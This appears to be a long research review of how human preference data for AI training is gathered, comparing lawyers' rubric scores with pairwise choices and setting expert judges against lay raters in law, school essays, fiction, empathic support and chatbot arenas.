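Using experts doesn't solve these problems. Zhao and colleagues' main theorem already assumes a perfect judge, and the loss remains. Experts do solve a different problem, which is mistaken judgments. An expert won't prefer a confident answer with the wrong number of electors, as a crowdworker might.

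Expertise can remove information from preference data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a learner can infer the size of the quality gap between two responses only from how inconsistently people choose between them. Suppose a group of lawyers always notices missed filing deadlines and misspelled client names, and always prefers the draft without the error. Both comparisons are then unanimous, so the data cannot show which mistake would lose the case. Lay readers who caught the misspelling every time but the missed deadline only half the time would produce even worse data, because their choices would make the spelling look more important.

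Experts can also judge how much better one answer is than another, if asked. A physician knows which of two errors could kill a patient, and a lawyer knows roughly what a missed deadline costs. The question needs careful wording, because a lawyer could reasonably answer with what she would pay, what her client would pay or what the mistake would cost in court. If asking it also added 6% to 10% to experts' labeling time, a half-hour comparison would take two or three minutes longer. However, Whitfill and Slocum's labelers were judging ordinary chatbot answers, and their estimates of value agreed only about two-thirds of the time on a small shared set. Testing would be needed to show whether specialists agree more closely on what a better answer is worth.

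## Controlled studies: expert work judged by rubric and by pairwise choice

Shah and colleagues tested untrained people on short tasks. Professional documents are longer, and experts often disagree about them. Yang and colleagues have run the most direct test of rubrics and pairwise choice on such documents. For their dataset, JudgmentBench, 51 practicing lawyers judged documents for 30 legal tasks, filling in a rubric for some tasks and choosing between pairs of documents for others.

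### How the lawyers judged the documents

The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey compiled in 2024. Former lawyers at large firms wrote them to resemble the work such firms bill for. One task is to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favor, and another is to draft questions for potential jurors. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it. The rubrics award points for structure, style and substance, and subtract them for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

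To compare the two methods, the researchers needed to know which documents were better without relying on either method. Court outcomes don't help much, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. Instead, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at one of three levels (excellent, good or intermediate). Its instructions specified that level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years of practice had reviewed several ways of varying quality, including using different models, and found this one realistic for the work of junior lawyers. The model wrote 50 versions for every task and level, so that no result would depend on one unusual document.

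The labels describe the model's instructions, which it may not have followed perfectly. The differences between neighboring levels were detectable but modest. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good document to the intermediate one in 67 of 100.

The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. They received the tasks in random order and switched methods after each one. With the rubric, a lawyer scored three documents, one from each level. With pairwise choice, she compared every pair among three such documents, making three choices with no ties allowed. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. This kept a lawyer's scores from influencing her choices, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether her choices agreed with her own scores for the same documents. In total, the lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices in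 about 242 hours.

### Why a modest difference looks enormous

For each task, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments into two rankings of the three levels, one from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pairwise choices and one from the average rubric scores. Their main result is how closely each ranking matched the intended order, measured by Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 for the right order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for random orders. With only three levels, swapping two neighbors lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Across the 30 tasks, the correlation averaged 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the rubrics.

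A second measure, based on single judgments, is the share of pairs in which a lawyer chose the higher-level document or gave it more points, with tied rubric scores counting as half. Pairwise choices scored 66.9% and rubrics 54.2%, where guessing would score 50%.

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
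| Tasks with good above intermediate, after pooling | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with excellent above good, after pooling | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate, after pooling | 97% | 57% |
| Median time | 1.92 minutes per pair | 4.74 minutes per document |

The two measures differ so much because of pooling. Each task has three pairs of levels, so 1,530 choices come to 17 per pair. If each lawyer independently picks the higher-level document 67% of the time, a majority of 17 lawyers is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time. Pooling widens a 13-point gap between single judgments to nearly 30 points between majorities.

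The assumption of independence seems reasonable. Two lawyers who each had a 67% chance of favoring the higher level, regardless of the other's view, would agree about 56% of the time. The lawyers in the study agreed 55.3% of the time.

The pooled rubric scores did slightly worse than the calculation implied, and none of their three figures differs significantly from chance. With 30 tasks, this could be bad luck. But Yang and colleagues note that averaging removes only errors that differ between lawyers. If the rubric itself leads lawyers to score the wrong document higher, adding lawyers makes the wrong ranking more certain.

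The difference between the methods is statistically significant on both measures. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.494 to 1.021 for the rank correlations and 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points for single judgments. The rank correlations are more relevant to someone who wants to rank three models with a panel of lawyers. The single-judgment result matters more to a developer with one choice per pair, whose labels would be about 67% accurate by this standard. Pooling similar pairs helps only if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

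Pairwise choices were also quicker than rubric scoring. At the median time for each method, ranking three documents takes under 6 minutes with three choices and about 14 minutes with three rubric scores.

### Why the rubrics separated the documents so poorly

The lawyers' scores were spread across the whole range, so the rubric could still rank documents overall, but its individual criteria rarely separated better documents from worse ones. Yang and colleagues took every criterion that awards points and compared the scores of documents from different levels. About three quarters of the comparisons were ties. When they compared excellent documents with intermediate ones, the excellent document got more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Excluding ties, the excellent document scored higher only 57% of the time.

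A possible reason is that the rubrics' criteria were relevant to quality but too coarse to distinguish excellent work from intermediate work. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 67 of those criteria matched one of the six qualities that the researchers had varied. Most of the 67 concerned completeness. A criterion of this kind might give both an excellent memo and an intermediate one a point for mentioning a filing deadline, even if only the excellent memo explains what the client loses by missing it.

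Deductions had little effect when people did the scoring but a large effect when GPT-5.4 did. Removing them from the pooled human scores raised the share of tasks in which excellent documents scored above intermediate ones from 57% to 63%, and the share in which good scored above intermediate from 60% to 63%. The comparison of excellent and good didn't change. Before deductions, GPT-5.4 gave the intermediate, good and excellent documents an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, which is the intended order. It then subtracted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, which left 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. These deductions lowered the share of tasks in which it put excellent above intermediate from 83% to 37%. Better documents were also longer, so they may have offered more places to find fault. Anyone who uses an LLM judge to compute a rubric reward should check for this effect.

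Research on education offers another explanation for weak rubrics, the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a piece of work influences the score on each criterion. For example, a teacher who admires an essay's argument may also overrate its punctuation. If this happens, ten criterion scores contain much less information than ten separate judgments would, and a developer who pays for detailed rubric data gets mostly the rater's overall impression.

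The JudgmentBench results don't look like a halo effect, however. Under a halo effect, a lawyer who clearly preferred one document overall would have scored it higher on one criterion after another, and her totals would have ranked the documents about as well as her choices did. Instead, most criteria produced ties. If anything, the rubrics seem to have kept the lawyers' overall impressions out of the scores. Rubrics are meant to do this, but here the overall impressions matched the intended ranking better than the criterion scores did.

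### The longer document usually won

Claude wrote more when asked for better work. In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level document was also the longer one, and excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Always picking the longer document would have been more accurate than any human in the study. The 67% in the main result could therefore reflect the quality of the legal work, a preference for longer documents, or both.

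To separate the two, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge again. They took pairs that each lawyer had already judged, kept the excellent document, and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. In 300 such comparisons, the lawyers' preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so they now preferred the weaker document more often than not.

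A simple model splits the original advantage into two parts. Let Q be the part that stays when the lengths are reversed and L the part that changes sign:

before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. About 66% of the advantage above chance was therefore associated with length, though the confidence interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%. Under the model, lawyers would prefer the excellent document 57% of the time if length were balanced.

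The 57% is not far above the 54% for single rubric scores, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 57% comes from a small group of lawyers and only from pairs that included an excellent document, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Pooling the lawyers' choices would also help less. If each of 17 lawyers were right 57% of the time, the majority would be right about 72% of the time, compared with the 93% expected without the correction.

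Preferring the longer document isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer memo may cover more issues, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker documents as well as lengthening them. But the time the lawyers took suggests that many relied on a general impression. At 300 words a minute, a lawyer could read fewer than 600 words in 1.92 minutes. In half of the pairs, the difference in length alone was about 600 words or more, so most lawyers must have skimmed. Choices matched the intended order somewhat more often in the slower half of evaluations (71%) than in the faster half (65%).

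A larger gap in length didn't make the lawyers more likely to prefer the longer document, which complicates the idea that they simply reward length. The higher level received 64.0% of choices in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers may have noticed which document was longer but paid little attention to how much longer it was.

The study's partners, Snorkel AI and Harvey, have commercial interests, and both had researchers on the team. Snorkel, which supplies expert data to AI developers, recruited 40 of the 51 lawyers and typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour. The other 11 worked for two large law firms and took part through the firms' pro bono programs. Harvey supplied the tasks and the rubrics. The result doesn't obviously serve Harvey's interests, since its own rubrics performed poorly. The researchers have released the data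 and code so others can check them.

They didn't train a model on either kind of judgment. Rubrics that rank documents poorly might still make useful training rewards, and Gunjal and colleagues have successfully trained models in medicine and science with their own rubrics.

### Evidence from school essays

Schools have compared the two methods for much longer than AI developers have. Advocates of comparative judgment, which scores essays through repeated pairwise choices, say it works because people are better at comparing than rating. But it also usually collects many more opinions on each essay than ordinary marking, where one examiner gives one mark.

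Benton and Gallacher separated these two effects in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), using 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. One group of examiners had judged randomly chosen pairs of essays, and 17 other examiners had each marked every essay in the usual way. For each comparison the first group made, Benton and Gallacher took one of the 17 examiners' marks for the same two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. This gave them a second set of choices, with the same pairs and the same number of judgments, but based on marks instead of direct comparisons.

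They then checked how well each method's scores correlated with the students' results on other English assessments:

| Method | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with language coursework | Correlation with literature results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary mark | 7 min | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average of two ordinary marks | 14 min | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Real pairwise choices, about 13 per essay | 23.5 min | 0.57 | 0.61 |
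| Choices rebuilt from marks | 94 min | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The rebuilt choices predicted the other results about as well as the real choices did, so for these essays, seeing two side by side didn't improve judgment. The gain over a single mark came from combining many judgments statistically. Each comparison took about 3.5 minutes, against an estimated 7 minutes per mark, but each essay had to appear in so many pairs that comparing took more than three times as long overall as marking each essay once. Two ordinary marks per essay gave about the same result in less time.

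Some examiners may not compare work in the way the theory assumes. The *Editorial* (2022) of the assessment journal *Research Matters* reports that some judges who were told not to mark the work found they could choose only by marking it.

Yang and colleagues got the opposite result from nearly the same calculation. Their 54% for single rubric scores also comes from turning marks into choices, by checking which of two documents the same lawyer scored higher. The two methods used almost the same number of judgments, so Benton and Gallacher's explanation can't account for the difference between 54% and 67%.

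The form of the marking criteria might explain the difference between the school and legal results. School examiners in England use mark schemes that describe levels of performance. One scheme asks for vocabulary that is "precise and subtle", which leaves the examiner to judge how good the writing is. An examiner who thinks one essay is better than another can usually give it a few more marks out of 40. Many of the legal criteria only let a lawyer record whether a document contains a particular point. School marks may therefore already include the overall judgment that the legal rubrics left out.

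Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested a simplified mark scheme meant to keep the benefits of many judgments without the time that comparisons take. Examiners placed each essay in a level for content and another for technical accuracy, without choosing an exact mark within the level. This took 3.13 minutes per essay, against 8.92 for full marking and 3.65 for comparing a pair. Walland and Benton also had examiners rank packs of ten essays, and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the students' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

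| Method | Judgments per essay | Examiner hours for 1,000 essays | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marking | 1 | 149 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Simplified levels | 1 | 52 | 0.62 |
| Simplified levels | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise choice | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise choice | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.58 |

Three examiners using the simplified scheme did better than one using the full scheme, in roughly the same total time. Pairwise choice needed twice the time to do as well. Walland and Benton gave each method a different set of essays so that examiners wouldn't speed up by recognizing them. The essays for the ranking method happened to be harder to predict from, and the differences among the three new methods weren't statistically significant, so the time savings are more certain than any difference in accuracy.

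JudgmentBench has no equivalent of the simplified scheme. The lawyers either worked through a detailed rubric or compared two documents. They never gave a single document a quick overall rating. Their pairwise choices may have done better because the lawyers were comparing documents, or because they were judging each one as a whole.

### Doubts about reliability figures

Advocates of comparative judgment often cite its high reliability, meaning the consistency of the final scores. The usual statistic is scale separation reliability:

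reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.4, the reliability is 0.9. The model estimates this error, so the reliability figure is only as trustworthy as the model.

Benton and Gallacher compared random pairing with adaptive pairing, in which software uses earlier choices to decide which pairs to show next. A separate group of examiners had judged the same 150 essays with the adaptive software. Adaptive pairing raised the reported reliability from 0.72 to 0.97, but its scores predicted the students' other results slightly less well than the scores from random pairs did.

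Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalyzed 101 datasets to compare the usual reliability statistic with a more direct check. For the check, they split the judges into two random groups, computed scores from each group separately and correlated the two sets. The median was 0.91 on the usual statistic and 0.79 on the split. Splitting the judges understates reliability because each group supplies only half of the choices, so the true reliability is probably between the two figures. In one unpublished study with nine novice judges, the usual statistic was 0.76 and the split gave 0.26. They advise researchers to require at least 0.8 on the usual statistic instead of the customary 0.7, and found that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

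Developers who collect preference data rarely get close to ten comparisons per answer, so they can't assume their labels are as reliable as published scores from comparative judgment. Reliability also doesn't guarantee that the judges reward the right thing. If every lawyer favors the longer memo, the scores will be very consistent even when the longer memo is worse.

Benton and Gallacher also tested for length bias. Very short essays got low scores, and very long ones did no better than average ones. The pattern was much the same for comparisons and marks. Unlike the lawyers, their judges were experienced examiners of that exam and read essays of only about 500 words. Comparing may be more prone to length bias when documents are too long to read in full and judges have no shared training.

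### Criteria that experts don't state

A rubric can also fail because experts use tacit criteria, which they apply but can't fully put into words. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested whether experts' own descriptions of their standards help a model predict their scores. Nine experts, three in language technology and six in the IT industry, scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality, and their reasons for the scores they gave some example proposals.

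The researchers then adapted a separate copy of a language model to each expert by changing selected weights based on a few examples. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. Given only the expert's background, the model was right between 20% and 39% of the time. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points on average and by 13 at most. Adding the experts' reasons for the example scores as well brought the average loss to about 5 points.

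The stated criteria should have helped if they accurately described how the experts scored. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' scoring was partly tacit. They also offer a simpler explanation. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so they may have rationalized decisions reached in some other way. Their standards may also have shifted. When the researchers had experts rescore some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point.

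The model may also have limited the results. It had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers tried only one editing technique. A stronger model might have used the criteria properly. The pattern across the six qualities is also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results for innovativeness and competitive advantage to the outside knowledge these require, but market size, which depends at least as much on outside knowledge, was among the easiest qualities to predict. The experts gave scores rather than pairwise choices, so the study doesn't show that choices would have captured whatever the criteria left out.

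JudgmentBench provides two further tests of the tacit explanation. If choices bring out knowledge that lawyers acquire over years of practice, the advantage over rubrics should be largest for the most experienced. Yang and colleagues found a more consistent advantage among very experienced lawyers, but it wasn't larger:

| Years of practice | Choices that match the intended order | Rubric scores that match it |
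|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 75% | 65% |
| 4 to 7 | 74% | 56% |
| 8 to 11 | 68% | 56% |
| 12 to 15 | 69% | 51% |
| 16 to 19 | 64% | 55% |
| 20 or more | 56% | 51% |

Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice had the smallest advantage, and their choices matched the intended order less often than any other group's. This group had only seven lawyers, and two others had only three each, so the differences may be noise. Senior lawyers may also have had good reasons to disagree with the intended order. For example, a partner who values brevity could prefer the shorter memo.

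In the second test, Yang and colleagues had eight language models judge the same documents. All eight matched the intended order more often when choosing between two documents than when scoring them with the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level document 89% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did, but its rubric scores matched the intended order only 47% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 82% and 53%. An earlier Claude model wrote the documents, which may have made the levels easier for Claude Opus 4.8 to recognize, but that doesn't explain Gemini's result. The models could detect differences between the three levels without having practiced law, even though the rubric scores didn't capture those differences.

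### Weighing the explanations

The rubrics probably did poorly more because of how people wrote them than because of any limit on what a rubric can express. The researchers produced the three levels by naming six qualities in plain English, so they had already put the relevant standards into words. A rubric that rated how deeply a memo analyzed the consequences of a clause, on a scale with described levels, might have ranked the documents much better than one that checked whether the memo mentioned the clause. Yang and colleagues accept that different rubrics could have done better.

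Length is the best-supported explanation for why the pairwise choices succeeded, because it is the only one the researchers tested by experiment. It leaves about 7 points of the advantage over chance unexplained (confidence interval 0.7 to 13.2). Those points would have to come from easier judgment, tacit criteria, or other cues the lawyers could notice while skimming, such as headings or tables.

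It is still plausible that pairwise comparison helps because it is easier than scoring. Comparing was faster, and it worked for junior lawyers, who have less tacit knowledge to draw on. But in the school essay study, comparing had no automatic advantage over a mark scheme that let examiners record an overall judgment. The evidence that comparison captures tacit criteria is weaker still. Lin and colleagues' result has several other explanations, and JudgmentBench built its quality differences from a written list, so it couldn't detect standards that nobody can name. Real legal work may well depend on such standards, for example a sense of what a particular judge will tolerate.

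A better test would use documents of equal length by lawyers or models with different strengths. Some lawyers would compare the documents in pairs, some would give each a quick overall rating, and some would score them with rubrics they had written themselves. If the pairwise choices still ranked the documents better than the overall ratings did, the advantage would come from comparing. If the choices and overall ratings both beat the rubrics, even after the lawyers had revised them several times, the case for tacit criteria would be much stronger.

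## Comparisons of experts with lay readers

Every human judge in JudgmentBench was a practicing lawyer, so its results can't show how much legal training affected the judgments. Measuring that effect requires a study in which experts and lay readers judge the same texts.

Expertise could improve a preference dataset in three ways. Experts may notice errors that lay readers miss, such as a deadline in the supplier letter that breaches the contract. They may agree with each other more often, so the developer needs fewer judgments per pair. Or they may have different taste, and like a letter other readers would find dull. A wrong deadline hurts the client no matter who reads the letter, but a lawyer's taste in prose is worth paying for only if the developer wants a model that writes the way lawyers like.

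### Fiction writers and general readers

A short passage of fiction has few facts to get wrong, so readers' disagreements about it are mostly about taste. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from graduate programs in creative writing, and paid them to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of what should happen in the new one. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt.

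For a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers were imitating. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with the three human excerpts for that author, making another 90 pairs.

Two groups then chose blind between paired excerpts, with no ties allowed. The experts were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the US and UK, recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants. For quality, both groups picked the better-written excerpt. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the excerpt closer to it. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair, making 10,920 choices in total.

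| | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: chose AI | Experts: κ | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI | General readers: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted models | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Quality, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Style, fine-tuned models | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

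An odds ratio above 1 favors the AI excerpts. These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are, because Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that the reader picks the human one. With only two options, one of these is the inverse of the other, so the result is the square of the ordinary odds. If readers pick the AI excerpt with probability p,

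odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The experts' 0.13 for quality means that they chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time. This is a preference of less than three to one for human writing, though 0.13 could be misread as nearly eight to one.

The κ columns show agreement within each group, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the quality of the prompted models' excerpts, the experts' κ of 0.41 means that two experts picked the same excerpt in roughly three pairs out of four. The general readers' κ of 0.08 means that two of them agreed about 55% of the time. The lawyers in JudgmentBench also agreed about 55% of the time, so professional training doesn't guarantee agreement. Agreement also depends on how much the texts differ. A novelist's prose and GPT-4o's differ more obviously than two legal memos by the same model.

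Agreement among general readers was low, but on quality they leaned toward the AI excerpts, the opposite of the experts' preference. Averaging over many general readers therefore doesn't recover the experts' verdict, although it would if they had the same taste as experts and only applied it less consistently. The New York Times got a similar result from a quiz with more than 86,000 participants, 54% of whom preferred the AI passages. General readers seem to want something different from what experts want, although the preference is weak and individuals vary a lot.

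### After training on the authors' books

Fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict. They now picked the AI excerpt 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality, and the general readers favored it even more. The models had learned from examples of good writing, without any training on readers' choices.

Much of what the experts had disliked was probably a recognizable AI style. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose texts with higher AI-detection scores. General readers' choices were much less closely related to the scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés explained only about 16% of the link between the scores and the experts' choices before fine-tuning, and practically none of it afterward.

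*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the two groups using majority votes. Its 28 experts, task and numbers of pairs match the earlier study's, so it is more a second look than a replication, with a smaller group of 131 lay judges. Before fine-tuning, the experts preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of pairs and the lay judges in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 points. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to 6.7 points. For style, the gap went from 19.3 points to −1.1, which means the experts then chose the AI excerpts slightly more often than the lay judges did.

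Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between experts and lay readers after fine-tuning, but they compared only 90 majority votes per group. The earlier study used all the individual choices of 516 general readers and still found a significant difference for both style and quality. By its figures, fine-tuning reduced the gap for quality from about 30 points to 12.

Experts are still useful when the gap between the two groups is smaller, because both groups can favor AI in about two thirds of pairs without favoring it in the same pairs. After fine-tuning, the experts' agreement on quality rose to a κ of 0.67, which means that two of them picked the same excerpt in about five pairs out of six, while the general readers barely agreed. The experts evidently still saw differences between individual excerpts that had little to do with whether a machine wrote them. A reward model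 would therefore have a clearer pattern to learn from their choices than from the general readers'. But each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so this result is based on 30 AI texts. The prompted models also date from 2024, and experts may be less hostile to the prose of current ones.

### What the two groups looked for

Readers in both studies had to explain their choices. Lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well, was organized or easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against the lay judges' 79, and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the syntax. Two experts often pointed to the same feature of a passage, for instance that it explained relationships the dialogue had already made clear.

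One lay judge of an imitation of David Foster Wallace asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for long sentences, so the complaint would be a mistake that any of his readers could correct if the question was how well the imitation matched his style. If the question was how good the writing was, the complaint would be a matter of taste, and plenty of people share it. A developer should therefore tell raters whether to judge stylistic match or quality.

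Experts don't always judge by expert criteria. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which excerpts were AI-generated, one admitted looking "primarily for just readability". The writers also came from a few similar programs, so part of their agreement may reflect a style those programs share.

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) modelled the preferences of 101 readers, using five existing datasets with 1,471 stories. The researchers converted the readers' original ratings, or yes-or-no verdicts on a list of criteria, into pairwise preferences. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict the preferred story from 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in sentiment. When they grouped readers by which features mattered most, most lay readers fell into one group and most critics and professional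 writers into the other. Literature students were split between the two. The lay group gave more weight to readability and sentence structure, and the expert group to range of themes, rhythm and emotional variation.

However, differences in the texts may partly explain the groups. The critics and the lay readers came from different datasets and never read the same stories. One set of lay readers compared stories by a small language model with stories by average writers, while the critics compared GPT-4's writing with an established novelist's, or several models' stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. A feature can only predict a reader's choices if it varies among the stories the reader saw. The two studies of imitated authors are better evidence of a difference in taste, because everyone judged the same pairs.

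### Empathy, first rated and then compared

Taste is harder to separate from skill when the text is meant to help someone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) reports judgments of 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models rated the conversations on scales of three to seven points. The 21 questions included how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions and how far they gave unsolicited advice.

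The median agreement between two experts was 0.58, on a version of κ that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the crowd's average rating and the experts' median rating was only 0.33. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a few examples scored by experts, reached 0.60. Crowdworkers gave higher ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but three others counted it as validation, encouragement to say more, or understanding.

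The lay raters seem to have missed errors, but ratings from the people who had asked for support complicate that explanation. In one of the four datasets, these people had rated how the replies made them feel, and the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did (median κ of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the support seekers may both just have been generous, which would raise their agreement without any shared insight. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the experts were right. The three experts were co-authors of the study, and one had trained with another, so they had reasons to agree with each other besides accuracy.

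Experts agreed most about behavior that anyone can point to in the text. Their median κ was 0.69 for encouraging the person to say more, which usually means asking questions, but 0.43 for demonstrating understanding. The behaviors they agreed on most are therefore also the easiest to write into a rubric, and here a model could apply written criteria about as consistently as the experts did.

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 968 people practiced comforting a simulated partner. A language model scored the conversations on six behaviors taken from research on good support. Then 150 lay raters compared pairs drawn from a sample of 150 conversations and chose the one in each pair that showed better empathic communication. A ranking computed from their choices with a Bradley-Terry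 model correlated at 0.75 with the language model's scores and at 0.85 with a ranking based on the language model's own pairwise choices.

So lay people who rate empathy poorly by expert standards can still rank conversations in much the same order as a ranking based on those standards. The switch from ratings to choices may not be the only reason, because the raters also had an easier question, about overall quality instead of a particular behavior, and the sample was spread evenly from the worst conversations to the best. Where two conversations differed by one point on the model's scale, the lay raters picked the higher-scoring one only 51% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 73% at five points and 93% at ten. No expert judged these conversations, so the study can't show whether experts would have done better on the closest pairs.

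### Support that only feels helpful

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that lay raters overlook something. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers distinguish between soothing someone, helping them see the situation differently, and endorsing their version of events. For example, a reply to someone whose sister missed their birthday could acknowledge that this hurts without agreeing that the sister is selfish.

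The friend and therapist personas were both more soothing than the default. But the friend agreed with the user's interpretation 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, and offered fewer alternative views. This could entrench a grievance, although Chi and colleagues didn't measure what happened to users afterward.

They then asked 94 lay adults, again recruited through Prolific, to rate the three replies to a post and check each one for the behaviors that two clinically trained annotators had looked for. A majority of lay raters spotted 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators had marked, and they rarely reported endorsement where both annotators saw none. The lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model trained on ratings like these would do little to discourage endorsement.

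The experts weren't a firm standard here either, since they agreed with each other on endorsement at a κ of only 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Counting only the cases they both marked makes the reference more reliable but leaves 30 cases, so the lay detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Nobody asked the annotators which reply they preferred. They might have noticed the endorsement and still liked the friend's reply, particularly if the user really had been treated unfairly. The study is therefore evidence about whether annotators notice endorsement, but it doesn't show whether experts would have penalized it in pairwise comparisons.

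### What a large crowd rewards

The best case for lay judgment comes from Prolific, which sells access to lay raters and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its report *The State of HUMAINE* covers votes by 23,707 people in the UK and US up to June 2026. Each participant chatted with two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice, then picked a winner or a tie overall and on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust.

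To see what wins votes, the company's researchers had a language model score the conversations. The more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering about 2.5 times as often as a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. Prolific's reported trends imply that these two kinds of win together make up only about a quarter of contests, and that the ratio between them has lately fallen to about 1.7 to 1 as models have become more alike in substance.

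Length didn't help an answer win, whereas the lawyers favored longer memos. These participants were reading replies to their own questions, and may have read them more closely than the lawyers read theirs. Even after adjusting for each model's overall quality, an answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 12% higher odds of winning. The same advantage in effectiveness raised the odds by 28%. Raters also slightly preferred answers with less well-calibrated confidence, which is worrying if they are judging medical or legal advice.

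Prolific also argues that individual style explains much more than demographics. It sorted votes by whether a rater's detailed verdicts all agreed with their overall pick, included some ties, or included at least one that contradicted it. Raters who showed a particular pattern once were 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again, while age, country, education and ethnicity had almost no relation to it. But these patterns describe how people decide, and knowing a rater's history hardly helped to predict which answer they would pick. No method got beyond about 66% accuracy. The headline claim that demographics explain about 1% refers only to how much raters wrote in their optional comments.

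Small differences in preference between groups can still reorder models that are nearly level, even when the differences are too weak to predict any single vote. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) of Prolific, ranked 28 models using an earlier round of the same data. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, about twice as much as for ethnicity or politics. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

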